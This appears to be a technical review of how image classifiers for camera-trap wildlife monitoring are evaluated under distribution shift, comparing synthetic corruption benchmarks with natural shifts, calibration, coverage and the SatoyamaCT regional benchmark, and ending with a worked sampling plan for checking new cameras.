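Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested whether scores on corrupted images help predict accuracy on a new dataset when scores on clean images are already known. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and used 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, including camera-trap photos. Scores on corrupted images behaved almost like scores on clean images and added little to the prediction. The best predictor of accuracy on a new dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task. This supports testing a camera-trap classifier on several groups of cameras whose images were not used in training.

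The choice of corruptions makes some difference. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 candidate types into six categories, most with an obvious theme such as blur, lighting or colour. They based the categories on overlap, counting two types as overlapping if training on either one made a network more robust to the other. They then assembled thousands of test sets and compared 21 models' loss of accuracy on each with their loss on five natural shifts.

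| Set of corruptions | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|
| 6 types from two categories | 0.668 |
| 6 types from six categories | 0.716 |
| 18 types from six categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |

Corruption sets with more types, more categories and equal numbers of types from each category did best. ImageNet-C is unbalanced, since seven of its 15 types are noise or blur and none mainly changes colour. The balanced sets have only a modest advantage, though, and ImageNet-C predicted results on ImageNet-V2 better than they did (0.857 against 0.785).

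The correlation of 0.857 is probably so much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNet-V2 because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss predicted from a model's standard accuracy. If better models lose less on both tests, the two losses will be correlated even when training against corruptions doesn't improve robustness to natural shift. A team can use the higher correlation when comparing finished models, but it should not expect training against corruptions to help at a new site.

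Even a corruption named after a natural condition may not predict how well models perform in that condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their results on artificial corruptions at severity level 3 with their results on real photos taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation was 0.759 for the average over all 15 corruption types and 0.867 for artificial and real snow. It was only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did (0.680). These correlations are not adjusted for accuracy on ordinary scenes either.

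Isolated corruptions are still useful for diagnosis, because any change in confidence between a photo and its damaged copy must come from the damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this reason for its own corruption test, and presents the results as kinds of failure, not as estimates of how often they occur. Corruptions such as sensor noise can also be the actual problem at a site, and testing for them is then useful even if the results don't predict how a classifier handles other shifts.

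### Calibration and coverage

No study seems to have tested whether models whose calibration or coverage holds up on corruptions also hold up under natural shift, after allowing for their calibration or coverage on clean data. Taori and colleagues ran this kind of test for accuracy.

There is some indirect evidence on calibration. Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration error varied largely independently of accuracy, so the findings on accuracy cannot simply be extended to it. Calibration also had a strong positive correlation with accuracy under shift on the camera-trap photos but a strong negative one on satellite images. The methods that Seligmann and colleagues tested ranked fairly differently on corrupted images than on photos from new cameras. However, *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) used artificial shifts to learn how changes in confidence relate to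 changes in accuracy, then predicted accuracy on natural shifts from that relation. Difference of confidence and a similar measure based on entropy predicted it better than the alternatives, so part of the relation between confidence and accuracy does carry over from artificial shifts to natural ones.

There is even less evidence on coverage. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, six networks had nearly the same coverage on ImageNet-V2 but very different coverage under heavy loss of contrast. This suggests that ranking networks by their coverage on corrupted images may be of little use for predicting their coverage under natural shift, although six networks are too few to settle the question.

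### What neither benchmark tests

Neither benchmark contains objects outside the label set. A prediction set for an unlisted species never contains the correct label, however well the threshold fits the listed species. If 3% of the photos at a new site show unlisted animals and coverage is 90% for the rest, overall coverage is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%. Selective prediction helps only if the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for those animals.

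The benchmarks also do not test gradual change. ImageNet-C's images have no dates, and iWildCam's tests do not follow a camera as vegetation grows, animals move in or the lens gets dirty. A confidence threshold could therefore work well on both benchmarks and still fail six months after installation.

ImageNet-C tests one type of image corruption at a time, and a classifier's results on each type do not determine its results on a combination. For example, blurring a noisy image can hide some of the noise, or it can remove the last outlines that were still visible.

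An average score on either benchmark predicts a classifier's performance at a new site only if the site has a similar mix of conditions.

### A benchmark with several kinds of shift

*SatoyamaCT*, the Japanese camera-trap benchmark, addresses some of these gaps. It contains 12,642 pictures of animals, cropped from photos taken in Mie and videos from Wakayama and Shizuoka. About 76% are infrared images taken at night. Five common species serve as known classes, and rarer ones, such as the badger and the red fox, as unknown species that the classifier should flag.

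In the main test, the classifier trains on two regions and is scored on the third. The table gives results for a simple classifier on top of BioCLIP, a network pretrained on images of living things. The last column gives the AUROC from a separate test that does not hold out regions. The AUROC is the probability that a random picture of an unknown species gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random picture of a known one. Guessing would give 0.5.

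| Region tested | Accuracy | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after | Accuracy on the most confident half | AUROC for unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 98.7% | 0.964 |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 98.6% | 0.844 |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 8.8% | 14.7% | 81.5% | 0.663 |

The classifier did worst in Wakayama on every measure. Temperature scaling made calibration worse there, probably because the classifier was underconfident on the other regions and the correction raised its confidence everywhere. Even before scaling, it labelled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs as deer with confidence of 0.97 to 0.99. Sending the less confident half of the pictures to experts raised accuracy on the rest to only 81.5%.

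An overall average would not show this variation between regions. The best detector of unknown species measures how much a fine-tuned network's answers vary when random units are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.955 over all regions together. The paper gives no regional figures for that detector, but the AUROC of the simpler one in the table ranges from 0.964 to 0.663 across regions.

Two further tests isolated smaller changes in camera placement and lighting. The researchers first held out one placement within Wakayama at a time. The simple classifier did worst in a field, where its accuracy was 47.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy in the field to 90.7%, but only to 72.5% when all of Wakayama was held out. The fine-tuned network therefore handled a short camera move much better than a move to another region. To test lighting alone, the researchers used only pictures of sika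 deer. A classifier trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the deer in infrared, and one trained on infrared pictures recognised 75% in colour.

Three regions are too few to estimate how common regions as difficult as Wakayama are. Equipment also differed between regions, which makes the two effects hard to separate, although Wakayama remained far harder than Shizuoka when the researchers used only video. Doubtful labels do not seem to explain the difference, since two experts agreed about as often on pictures from Wakayama as on those from Shizuoka.

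### How field systems set their thresholds

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* describes a system that sends alerts from camera traps in Africa. The system labels each photo with the species predicted for the detector's highest-confidence animal box, or as empty if that confidence is below 0.25. The researchers measured 90.1% accuracy on public datasets not used in its training. They used at most 1,000 photos per class from each dataset to keep common animals from dominating the score, so the result does not predict accuracy at a site where most photos are empty or show one species.

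*Standing on Open Shoulders* chose its thresholds by trying many values on validation photos. The best detector threshold was 0.50, but anything from 0.40 to 0.55 worked almost as well. On photos from other sources, the tuned thresholds left accuracy unchanged and lowered average recall. A tuned threshold therefore also needs to be checked on data from other sources, separately for each species.

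*DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a classifier for African tropical forests, can be used for crop-raiding alarms. Its ECE was 17% on the test videos, and it was mostly underconfident. An alarm threshold of 0.80 would therefore be stricter than it looks and could suppress alarms that were usually right. The paper advises users to recalibrate on held-out data before setting a threshold.

A weaker check uses the model's own confidence. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for mammals in the United Kingdom, reports how confident the model was on test photos and how many it flagged for review, but not how often it matched human labels. The paper treats a mean confidence of 0.968 on 33 images of curlew chicks as a sign that the model has learned the class. This is poor evidence because a model can be confident and wrong, as happened in Wakayama. The paper does tell users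 to validate the model locally, and describes the model as a starting point for new sites.

### A worked evaluation for new cameras

Suppose a project has labelled photos from 100 cameras and is about to install 20 more in a neighbouring forest. The numbers in this example are invented, and the statistics are calculated from them.

The project trains its classifier on 60 cameras. It uses 20 others to fit the temperature and set the thresholds for prediction sets and abstention, and keeps the last 20 for a single final test. If the cameras span several regions, it should also repeat the process with a whole region held out. It can keep bursts together by grouping photos from one site that are no more than 120 seconds apart, as *SatoyamaCT* does. Training a second copy without two or three of the species shows how the classifier responds to an animal that isn't on its list.

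The project team then makes damaged copies of the photos from the test cameras, using the kinds of damage they expect and a few combinations, such as fog with motion blur. They report the results in three ways.

| Breakdown | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| By corruption type and severity | Accuracy, mean confidence, Brier score, coverage and set size, with the actual setting beside each level | *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* found levels comparable only within a type |
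| By camera | Accuracy, coverage, answered share and selective error, including the worst few cameras | A good average can hide a site where the classifier fails |
| By class | Recall, coverage, share sent to reviewers and number of separate visits by the animal | Common species and empty frames dominate the totals |

The overall ECE is also worth reporting, for comparison with other work.

Once the new cameras are running, the project needs labels from them. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of an estimate from n independent photos is

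$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 300 photos, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within about 3.4 points of the true value. The standard error is 3 points with 100 photos and 1 point with 900.

Bursts raise the number of photos needed. The cameras in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* take five photos per trigger and start again at once if the animal is still there. If the outcomes within a burst of five have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for photos from one camera gives a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the project would need 1,260 photos to learn as much as from 300 independent ones. Labeling one random photo per visit, with visits at least 30 minutes apart, takes less work. If the project wants coverage per photo, it must then give long visits more weight.

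Differences between cameras further raise the number of photos needed. Suppose coverage varies from camera to camera with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 between photos from the same camera, even if they come from different visits. The project then needs 57 photos from each of its 20 cameras, or 1,140 in total, to match 300 independent ones. Labeling more photos from these cameras can never match more than 20/0.05 = 400 independent photos. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 200, so the project can reach 300 only by adding cameras.

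The way researchers group photos in a significance test can change the conclusion. *Standing on Open Shoulders* found a difference of 2.6 percentage points in accuracy between its system and an earlier one. The p-value was below 0.001 when the researchers grouped photos by burst, and 0.07 when they grouped them by the person or project that contributed them.

It is reasonable to label 30 photos from separate visits at each new camera, 600 in all. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard error for overall coverage is about 1.9 points. The same labels also allow a rough check of each camera. The chance of eight or more misses in 30 is below 1% if a camera's true coverage is 90%, and about 96% if it is 60%. It is therefore sensible to investigate any camera with at least eight misses, though smaller drops in coverage could go unnoticed.

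A species that appears in 1% of the photos will turn up only about six times among the 600. The project can search for more examples, but it should exclude them from the overall figure and should not search only among photos that the classifier already labels as that species. If overall coverage is too low, the project can use the labels from half of the cameras to reset the threshold and those from the other half to check it.

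The check also needs repeating as the seasons change. Five new photos from each camera, 100 in total, give a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is small enough to detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 80%.
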